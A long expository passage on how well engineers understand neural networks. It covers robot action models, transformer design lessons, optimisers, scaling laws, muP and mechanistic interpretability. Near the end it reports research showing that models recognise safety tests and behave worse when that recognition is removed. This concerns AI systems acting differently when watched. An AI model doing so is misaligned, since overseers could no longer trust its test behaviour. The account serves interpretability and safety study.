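Vision-language-action models extend the end-to-end approach to robots. They turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into movements. They have the same difficulty with requirements as a camera-driven car, and the instruction adds a second difficulty because people can phrase the same request in many ways.

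In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) write that methods for understanding these models fall far short of those in traditional robotics, where engineers have explicit models of how an arm moves. They looked for meaningful patterns in a model's internal activity and changed them while the model was running. They report that this altered the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and π0 on a physical arm, without further training.

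Suppose engineers find an internal pattern that accompanies fast movement, and the arm slows down when they reduce it. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed the pattern themselves, and it gives them a control they can name. It does not show that the arm will stay below a certain speed, since other parts of the network may speed it up in a situation they have not tried.

Finding such patterns is harder than in a model that only handles text. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes work on features that respond to only one kind of input, such as images of a thing but not the words for it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five robot models by Grant and colleagues, in which averaging a model's activity over all input positions allowed accurate reconstructions of the activity but lost information the robot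 needed to act. An analysis can therefore reconstruct a model's activity accurately and still miss what controls the robot's arm.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* examines how changes in wording affect the internal processing of two recent models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and describes itself as the first systematic study of this kind. A rule such as "move slowly when a person is near" would need one reliable internal signal for speed and another for the person. An arm's speed is easy to measure from outside, so engineers can test the speed signal against it. They would still have to show that the person signal responds to people in every posture, in bad light and half hidden behind a table.

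## Transformer design: which lessons carry over from one model to the next

The robot models that Häon and colleagues studied and today's chatbots are variations on one design, the transformer. Engineers have built many transformers since 2017 and keep publishing ideas for improving them, so researchers can check whether a lesson from one network works in the next. Most published improvements have failed that check. The lessons that held up best are about how training changes as a network grows.

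A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The length of the list is the network's width. Each layer first updates a token's list with a weighted average of information from other tokens, a step called attention. A function called softmax makes these weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. In "The cat slept because it was tired", a layer might give "cat" a weight of 0.7 when updating "it". A small feedforward network then processes each token separately. After many layers, the transformer gives a probability for every token that could come next. If it gave the right token a probability of p, its loss is −ln p, so a loss of 2.3 means a probability of about 10%. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

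### Fifty-one variants in one codebase

By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, each with experiments showing that it helped, but the best-known models used hardly any of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why. They rebuilt the changes in one codebase at Google and tested whether they still helped outside their inventors' own experiments.

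Their baseline had 223 million weights. They trained each variant to fill in missing passages of web text, and then trained it further on language-understanding tests called SuperGLUE, on summarising articles and on answering factual questions from memory. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. Nearly all the variants used the same training settings. Some of the results were:

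| Variant | Final loss | SuperGLUE score | Translation score | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 | 3.50 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 | 3.53 |
| RMS normalisation | 1.821 | 75.45 | 27.14 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 76.77 | 26.82 | 2.24 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.38 | 26.81 | 3.18 |
| Transparent attention | 1.874 | 54.31 | 26.80 | 3.33 |
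| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 70.13 | 23.91 | 0.88 |

SwiGLU changes the function inside the feedforward network, and RMS normalisation is a simpler way to keep a layer's numbers in a steady range. The Switch Transformer contains many feedforward networks and sends each token to only one of them. It has 1.1 billion weights but does about as much computation as the baseline.

Of the 51 variants, 15 reached a lower final loss than the baseline, one of them by only 0.004. Narang and colleagues noticed that most of the helpful changes were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. A change that helped on one task also did not always help on another. Transparent attention was slightly better than the baseline at translation but scored 17 points lower on SuperGLUE.

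One possible explanation was that their codebase was unusual, but one of the transformer's inventors had written its implementation, and other teams had used it for leading models. Their tasks covered most of the common uses of transformers at the time. To check for programming mistakes, they asked the inventors of 12 of the changes to review the code. The six who replied all said it was correct.

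The settings might also have suited the baseline better than the variants. To test this, the team tried 25 combinations of settings for the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182. This is weak evidence about the other variants, because the team retuned only one. The team's remaining explanation, that changes often do not transfer to other implementations and tasks, mostly restates the result and does not show what went wrong with any particular change.

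### Random seeds and a larger model

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 19 newer changes on models of 1.2 billion weights. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation have clearly transferred. Several families of language models had adopted them, so the baseline already included both.

The team measured average accuracy on 12 tests. They trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training text. The scores were 48.15%, 48.20% and 48.53%, so a researcher who runs each model once could mistake a lucky seed for an improvement. Testing many changes makes such a mistake more likely. If none of 19 changes had an effect and each comparison with the baseline had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about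 62%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, five changes were clearly harmful and only two were clearly helpful.

HybridNorm, one of the two that helped, then failed on a model with 3 billion weights. It rescales the feedforward network's output instead of its input, which can make activity grow from layer to layer. The smaller model, with 24 layers, had trained normally, but training the larger one, with 28 layers, broke down with all three random seeds.

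Seven changes that had beaten the baseline at 1.2 billion weights, most of them too narrowly to rule out luck, beat it again at 3 billion, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But their order changed, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues conclude that small models can show whether a change helps but not which change will help most. The first claim is uncertain because they trained the 3-billion-weight baseline only once, and an unlucky seed would make all seven changes look better than they are.

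A retest can also make an idea look worse than it is. HyperConnections, which adds extra links between layers, did badly here, but its inventors had reported success on a much larger model, and the retest used a version simplified to fit the shared code.

### Faster optimisers and badly tuned baselines

An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors on each batch of training text into changes to the weights. Most developers of large language models use one called AdamW. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, often claiming that these train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

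In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that many comparisons of new optimisers with AdamW used a badly tuned AdamW. They took a common recipe for a model of 100 million weights and changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. This made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser with a well-chosen learning rate could therefore have appeared up to twice as fast as AdamW without being any better.

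Comparing optimisers at the same settings is also unfair, because their best settings differ. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, works best at about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. AdamW's code runs on any network, much as EMYCIN's interpreter ran on any set of rules, but good settings for one network may be poor for another.

Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimisers one setting at a time, on models of up to 520 million weights, until further changes made no real difference. To compare speeds, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training text. If another optimiser reaches a certain loss after 10 billion tokens, and AdamW would need 14 billion according to the curve, the speedup is 1.4. No optimiser had a speedup above 1.4. The best ones, such as Muon and Soap, adjust a layer's weights together as a table instead of separately. Their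 speedup was about 1.3 on small models but only 1.1 on a model of 1.2 billion weights, where they no longer improved test scores. Some optimisers were ahead early in training but behind by the end, so comparing them halfway through could give the wrong ranking.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the decline. They report a steady speedup of about 1.4 times for Muon, Soap and an optimiser called Shampoo in models from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, as long as the learning rate and weight decay are scaled correctly with model size. When they scaled these settings wrongly, the speedup quickly disappeared. They note that small mistakes matter because, in language models, a 2% difference in loss can be equivalent to a 40% difference in computation.

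Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones. They checked the prediction with a full search for AdamW but describe no such search for Muon, so the settings for Muon may have been slightly worse. The two teams also trained on different text and for different lengths of time. Muon has since been part of successful training runs for models with a trillion weights, which shows that it works at that size but not how much faster it is than a well-tuned AdamW.

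### Changing anything changes everything

Settings and design changes are hard to carry over because they affect each other. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In their example, adding an input to a trained system can change how the system uses all its other inputs.

Suppose a taxi company charges 1 euro per kilometre plus 1 euro per minute, and a trip usually takes 2 minutes per kilometre. A program trained to predict fares from distance alone will learn a weight of about 3 euros per kilometre. If an engineer then adds trip duration as an input and retrains the program, the weight on distance falls to 1, even though the prices haven't changed. Copying the original weight of 3 into another program that also uses duration would make it overcharge passengers.

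In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect in small language models. If improvements were independent, their savings would multiply, so two changes that each halve the necessary computation would together cut it to a quarter. They started from an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains from the transformer and later refinements predicted a model 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

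XCON's programmers also had trouble with interactions between rules, but they could read the rules that conflicted. An engineer who finds that two changes to a transformer interact usually has only measurements and has to guess the cause.

### Gains that depend on size

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They think much of the difference comes from changes that help more as computation grows.

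The switch from LSTMs to transformers is their main example. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. They estimate that a typical notable model of 2023 took about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. If the trend continued to that scale, even an early style of transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Refinements to the transformer after 2017, by contrast, helped by about the same factor at every size they tested.

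The figure of 352 is extrapolated far beyond their models, which had at most 29 million weights. They warn that it is sensitive to how LSTMs improve with size, which few people have studied. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) regards it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large models. The experiments on small models support that claim but leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

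If the value of a design idea depends on the size of the model, a researcher with a small budget could reject an idea that would be valuable in a large model. It would also be hard to say how fast algorithms are improving. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same refinement, a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only some parts of the network. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs with the same computing budget, but it does not rise relative to ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as high as theirs.

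### Predicting a large model from small ones

Although individual design changes are unreliable, the loss of a whole family of models is often easy to predict. A scaling law describes how the loss falls as engineers use more computation. A common form is

L(C) = E + A C^(−α)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations in training and L is the loss. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants A and α come from fitting the curve to small models. For their transformers, Gundlach and colleagues put E at 1.9 and α at 0.093.

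Suppose a small model reaches a loss of 4.60 after 10¹⁶ operations. The part above E is 2.70. Each time the computation grows 100-fold, that part shrinks by a factor of 100^(−0.093), or about 0.65:

| Operations | Loss above E | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.76 | 3.66 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.15 | 3.05 |
| 10²² | 0.75 | 2.65 |

An engineer can use such a table to decide whether a larger model is worth its price. Halving the part above E takes about 1,700 times as much computation.

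The prediction's accuracy depends on the exponent, α. Another study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found values of α between 0.092 and 0.106. With 0.106, the predicted loss at 10²² operations is 2.52 instead of 2.65. Under the original curve, reaching the lower loss would take about seven times as much computation.

A scaling law is also a lesson from particular networks, and can fail on larger ones. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to recommend spending extra computation mainly on larger models, with a smaller increase in training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so with 100 times the computation, a model should have 10 times as many weights and train on 10 times as much text. The usual rule of thumb is now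 about 20 training tokens per weight. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models and to leaving some of the weights out of the count.

The same kind of curve can predict settings. Wen and colleagues used one to choose AdamW's settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter model, and the resulting loss was within 0.003 of the best they found by searching. This is a good example of transfer that required no knowledge of what any weight in the model does.

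For the same reason, a scaling law cannot show what a model will be able to do. Loss and test scores usually improve together, but Zhao and colleagues found an exception when they tested a form of attention whose weights do not have to add up to 1. The model that used it had a loss only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 32%, compared with 48% for the baseline.

### From width 256 to width 4,096

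Maximal update parametrisation, or muP, is a set of rules for transferring settings from a narrow network to a wide one. The rules are based on a reason why a setting should change, whereas a scaling law is a curve fitted to past results.

A unit in a hidden layer adds up its weighted inputs:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where d is the width of the layer below. Before training, the weights are random, some positive and some negative, so many of the terms cancel. The typical size of the total then grows with √d, and engineers keep it steady by making the starting weights smaller in proportion to 1/√d.

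The changes made by training do not cancel in the same way. Each weight moves in a direction that depends on its own input, so for that input and similar ones, the changes all push the total in the same direction. The optimiser Adam, on which AdamW is based, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, however large or small the error signal is. If the inputs are about 1 in size, the total therefore changes by about

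Δh ≈ d × η

Suppose engineers find that a learning rate of 0.0016 works best at width 256. One step then changes h by about 256 × 0.0016 = 0.41. If they use the same rate at width 4,096, one step changes h by about 6.6, which could easily disrupt training. Under muP, the learning rate falls in proportion to width:

η = 0.0016 × 256 / 4,096 = 0.0001

The change is then 4,096 × 0.0001 = 0.41, the same as in the narrow network. The starting weights shrink only by a factor of 4, the square root of 16. These rules apply to hidden layers, and the input and output layers have their own. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) similarly describes the purpose of muP as keeping the size of each update steady relative to the weights.

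The savings can be large. According to *σTransfer* (2026), the inventors of muP tuned a model of 40 million weights and used its settings to train one of 6.7 billion. The search used about 7% as much compute as training the large model once. *GQA-μP* (2026) reports that engineers have since used the method on models of at least 13 billion weights. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that as width grows, the best learning rate settles at a fixed value under muP's scaling but shifts significantly under the standard one. The proof covers only linear networks, which are much simpler than transformers.

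The method has several known limits:

- The original rules cover width. Making a network deeper requires further rules.
- They fail for grouped-query attention, a common way to save memory by letting several parts of the attention step share data. *GQA-μP* derives new ones for it.
- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that the transfer works mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust the weight decay.
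- Settings that prevent a network from memorising its training data generally do not transfer, according to *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026).
- The theory describes what happens as width approaches infinity. Qiu and colleagues found that with some optimisers the best learning rate still drifts at realistic widths.

Because muP explains why its rules work, engineers can work out a new rule when something changes, such as the optimizer. Qiu and colleagues did this for Muon and found that its learning rate should depend on the square root of the ratio of a layer's outputs to its inputs. If a layer has as many outputs as inputs, that ratio is 1 at every width, so the learning rate should stay the same as the layer widens. Some teams had applied Adam's rule to Muon, which would cut the rate 16-fold between widths 256 and 4,096. They had copied a rule without the condition that made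 it work, which is the kind of mistake Horswill's analysis of Polly was meant to prevent.

HybridNorm may have failed because its learning rate was too high for the larger model. Zhao and colleagues widened their network from 2,048 to 3,072 but kept the learning rate at 0.0003 so that every variant had the same recipe. Under muP, the hidden layers' rate would have fallen to 0.0002. The lower rate might not have prevented the failure, since the larger model was also deeper, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different settings could have stabilised it.

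### What the recipe leaves unexplained

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that building in human knowledge helps in the short term, but general methods that use more computation eventually do better as computation gets cheaper. He also thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He therefore argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe objects or space, and build in only methods that can discover such things.

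The history of language models largely supports him, since scaling laws and muP apply without anyone knowing what a network has learned about language. But his principle doesn't help much in choosing between general methods. LSTMs and transformers both learn from text without built-in grammar, yet Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain since 2012 to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. People invented the transformer, and they needed experiments to find out how much better it was.

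Developers can keep improving AI systems without understanding them well because they can train directly for whatever they measure. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where practical and ethical limits prevent researchers from improving treatments by constantly testing them against a score. It concludes that AI systems' abilities advance faster than the science needed to explain them.

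Lillicrap and Kording, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), suggest that people can understand a network's architecture, training objective and learning rule, rather than the weights that result. The successful lessons about transformers fit this view well, since SwiGLU and RMS normalisation are parts of the architecture and muP is a rule about learning.

However, Zhao and colleagues' three baseline models had the same architecture, objective and learning rule, and their scores still differed. If two of these models answer the same question differently, the features they share cannot explain why. Repeating a training run with the same seed might reproduce one of the answers, but it would not show how the network arrived at it. Sutton's principle does not help either, because it is about which methods to use, not the networks they produce. An engineer who has to predict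 a particular model's next mistake needs to know something about its weights.

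## Modular addition and language models: reading the mechanism out of trained weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn a network's weights back into an algorithm that a person can follow, and they sometimes succeed. Their best-understood case is a small transformer that does modular addition. With language models, they have so far recovered only fragments.

### Addition on a circle

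Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The result of adding two numbers modulo 113 is the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of its size or order. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but still did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

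The weights showed that the network had learned to place the numbers on circles and add their angles. The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. To add 10 and 3:

1. Turn each number into an angle and store its cosine and sine. For 10, A is 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. For 3, B is 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1.
2. Use two standard identities to get the cosine and sine of the total angle:

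cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

3. Score every possible answer, with angle C, by cos(A + B − C). The total angle is 30 degrees, so 1 o'clock scores 1, 2 o'clock scores 0.87 and 7 o'clock scores −1. The highest score wins.

With 113 numbers, neighbours on the circle are only about 3 degrees apart, so some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. The network solves this by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart (its five frequencies). On the first circle, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, one place short of a full turn, but on the second it scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right one 5.

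Wave patterns in the weights could have been a side effect of something else, so Nanda and colleagues changed parts of the network and measured its loss on the test pairs:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything but the five frequencies from the output | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns of hidden activity that carry the sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
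| Remove those ten patterns | 5.27 |

Guessing at random would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73, so without the ten patterns the network did worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output also seriously hurt performance, while removing any other frequency did not. These results are much stronger evidence about a mechanism than NETtalk's clusters were.

The explanation also changed how the researchers understood the sudden improvement. The circuit for adding angles grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on the test pairs barely moved. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. But the researchers tracked this growth using the five frequencies of the finished network, and could not predict when the jump would come.

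### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that a transformer slightly different from the one Nanda's team had studied seemed to add in another way. They called the method from Nanda's team "the clock". It has to multiply one number's cosine by the other's, and attention can do this because the weight it computes from one token multiplies information from another. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights so that the layer could only add its inputs together, the network still learned the task, by a method they called "the pizza".

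The pizza uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. Three pairs of hours that add up to 1 o'clock show how it works:

| Sum | Angles | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 11 + 2 | 330° and 60° | 15° | 0.71 |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling the angle of either direction along that line gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza. To find the slice, the network needs only absolute values, which ReLU units can easily compute.

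The weakness is pairs on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoints of 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network's scores for those pairs are weak. In symbols, the two methods score an answer as follows:

clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With only one circle left, that network got 33% of sums right, and with three it got 91%. Extra circles can help because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

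Zhong and colleagues moved networks from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm by gradually restoring normal attention. Wider networks needed more attention to make the switch. Only about 34% of their one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others used lines or looping curves, which the researchers left for later work.

### One algorithm at a more abstract level

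In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the different methods small networks learn for the same sums are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. If the methods were unrelated, an engineer hoping to reuse an explanation might have to start again with every network.

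The ordinary theorem identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

Each frequency in a network provides this kind of clue. When adding modulo 66, units with frequency 11 can pick out all the answers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. When adding modulo 113, the groups are only approximate, because no frequency divides 113 evenly. Each group contains answers that are close together on one of the circles. For example, two answers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle with steps of 14, so units with that frequency support both, and units with other frequencies distinguish between them.

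Although this description is general, it made predictions that could have failed. One was that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this over a wide range of moduli. The exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no learned code for the numbers, which use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. They also found that, when adding modulo 66, all their types of network tended to use frequencies that give exact groups.

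In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later examined 703 networks. They reported that networks with normal attention and networks with fixed attention feed almost the same information into the hidden layer. They also found the pizza's midpoints in both the clock network and the pizza network that Zhong's team had published. They concluded that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

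The newer claim is compatible with the tests by Nanda and colleagues. It concerns the input to the hidden layer, while those tests showed that the layer's output carries the cosine and sine of the total angle. ReLU units can turn midpoints into approximately those cosines and sines, as the pizza algorithm does. So even in this very small network, careful interventions left an important step open to another interpretation.

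The networks therefore share the general strategy of combining clues from several frequencies, but differ in which frequencies they use and which units carry them. An engineer can use the shared strategy to decide what to look for in a new network, but still has to measure the rest. Expecting the same strategy in other tasks is riskier. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used the explanation of modular addition to study whether mechanisms recur across networks. McCracken and colleagues report that the paper also applied a generalised version of the explanation to networks that combine permutations, and that a later team that trained networks in the same way found a different mechanism.

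Details the abstract description omits can also matter in practice. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, changed only how strongly each unit's weights responded to errors. The networks still learned to add angles, but the number of units doing most of the computation in the first hidden layer rose from about 154 to about 254 out of 256. Networks that spread the computation widely coped better when the researchers deleted units at random, while those that concentrated it later learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their idle units. Someone choosing a network to adapt to a new task would want to know how widely its computation is spread, which can't be determined from the algorithm alone.

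### More features than units

Most hidden units in Nanda's network responded to a single frequency, but one unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps a programming symbol and a city. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the combined activity of many units. A feature is something the network represents, such as a place or a grammatical role, although *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* still calls the notion "fuzzy".

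Suppose two units have to represent three features, A, B and C. Their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The reading for a feature is the sum of each unit's activity multiplied by the matching number in that feature's direction. If only B is present, the reading is 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, and a ReLU unit turns the negative readings into 0. If A and B are both present, the reading for each is only 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, such as cities and programming symbols.

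Researchers try to undo superposition with a feature dictionary. They train a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity h as a sum of many possible directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each with a strength f₁, f₂ and so on that is zero or positive. Training reduces

|h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first part of the formula penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. In the example, the activity (−0.5, 0.87) could mean B at strength 1, or B at strength 2 with A and C each at strength 1, because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. The second part favours B alone. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate each feature and names it.

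### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A dictionary lists features but not how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method from the AI company Anthropic for tracing these connections. Researchers build a replacement model that uses features in place of the feedforward networks, then graph how the features affect each other on one prompt.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The graph also showed a more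 direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model relied only partly on that step.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The second path is addition modulo 10, though the model seemed to rely on something like a memorised table for it.

Some mechanisms recur across contexts within a model. Willison (2025) highlights the finding that a model uses similar circuits to process the same prompt in three languages. This gives some hope that one explanation can cover many prompts, but the evidence comes from only one model.

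The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those insights captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Each graph describes a single prompt, and the model might use a different mechanism if the question were rephrased.

### Training a model to be readable

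Another approach is to train a model that is easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Disabling only those circuits badly damaged the model's performance.

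One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. A person can follow this circuit almost as easily as one of MYCIN's rules.

The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, making the weights sparser made a model more readable but less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. The team also trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, which might eventually help to explain models that people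 already use.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. It also notes that one weight can do something different in each of many circuits. An explanation that works on one kind of text may therefore be incomplete on another.

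### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues try to identify which of a model's internal representations it could put into words. This is a narrower goal than finding a whole mechanism.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the chance of each word appearing next or later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts, because one prompt would mostly show how the model uses the activity in that context. They can then take the activity at any point in a new text and list the words it makes more likely on average.

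When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read code containing a mistake, the list showed that it had noticed the bug. When researchers asked it to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared on the list, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. Suppressing these representations left the model's writing fluent, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that the model uses them to reason as well as to speak.

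The method may also reveal information that is missing from a model's output. In some safety tests, it turned up the words "fake" and "fictional", suggesting that the model recognised the test. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes behaved harmfully in ways it otherwise had not. Good behaviour in such tests may therefore not predict how a model will behave in use.

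Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the brain's global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions led Anthropic to revise parts of the report before publication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work neither shows nor rules out subjective experience.

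The lens only finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Most of the model's features also lie outside the workspace. Even so, the work suggests that part of a large network's activity is less opaque than Minsky expected.

### Simple methods and partial explanations

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has lowered his ambitions for the field. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

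One reason is that simpler methods often work as well or better. A probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity that researchers train to detect one thing. To build one for harmful requests, they record the activity for a few thousand harmful and harmless requests and fit weights that separate the two. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes based on feature dictionaries, especially for kinds of request absent from the training data. A dictionary may divide the activity in a way that looks sensible to people but loses information needed for the task.

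*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published at the end of November 2025, proposes judging research by its results on proxy tasks. These are measurable problems that stand in for a real safety goal, such as detecting whether a model is hiding something. The paper recommends starting with the simplest methods and developing new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of a Claude Sonnet model that could tell when people were testing it. Researchers at Anthropic dealt with this more effectively by steering, which means adjusting the model's internal activity directly, than by using more complex tools.

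A method can be useful without explaining the whole model, which answers the objection about partial coverage. The Dallas graph shows that a model can take an intermediate step without writing it down, even if the graph doesn't cover every prompt. Proxy tasks make researchers less likely to accept an explanation just because it sounds plausible.

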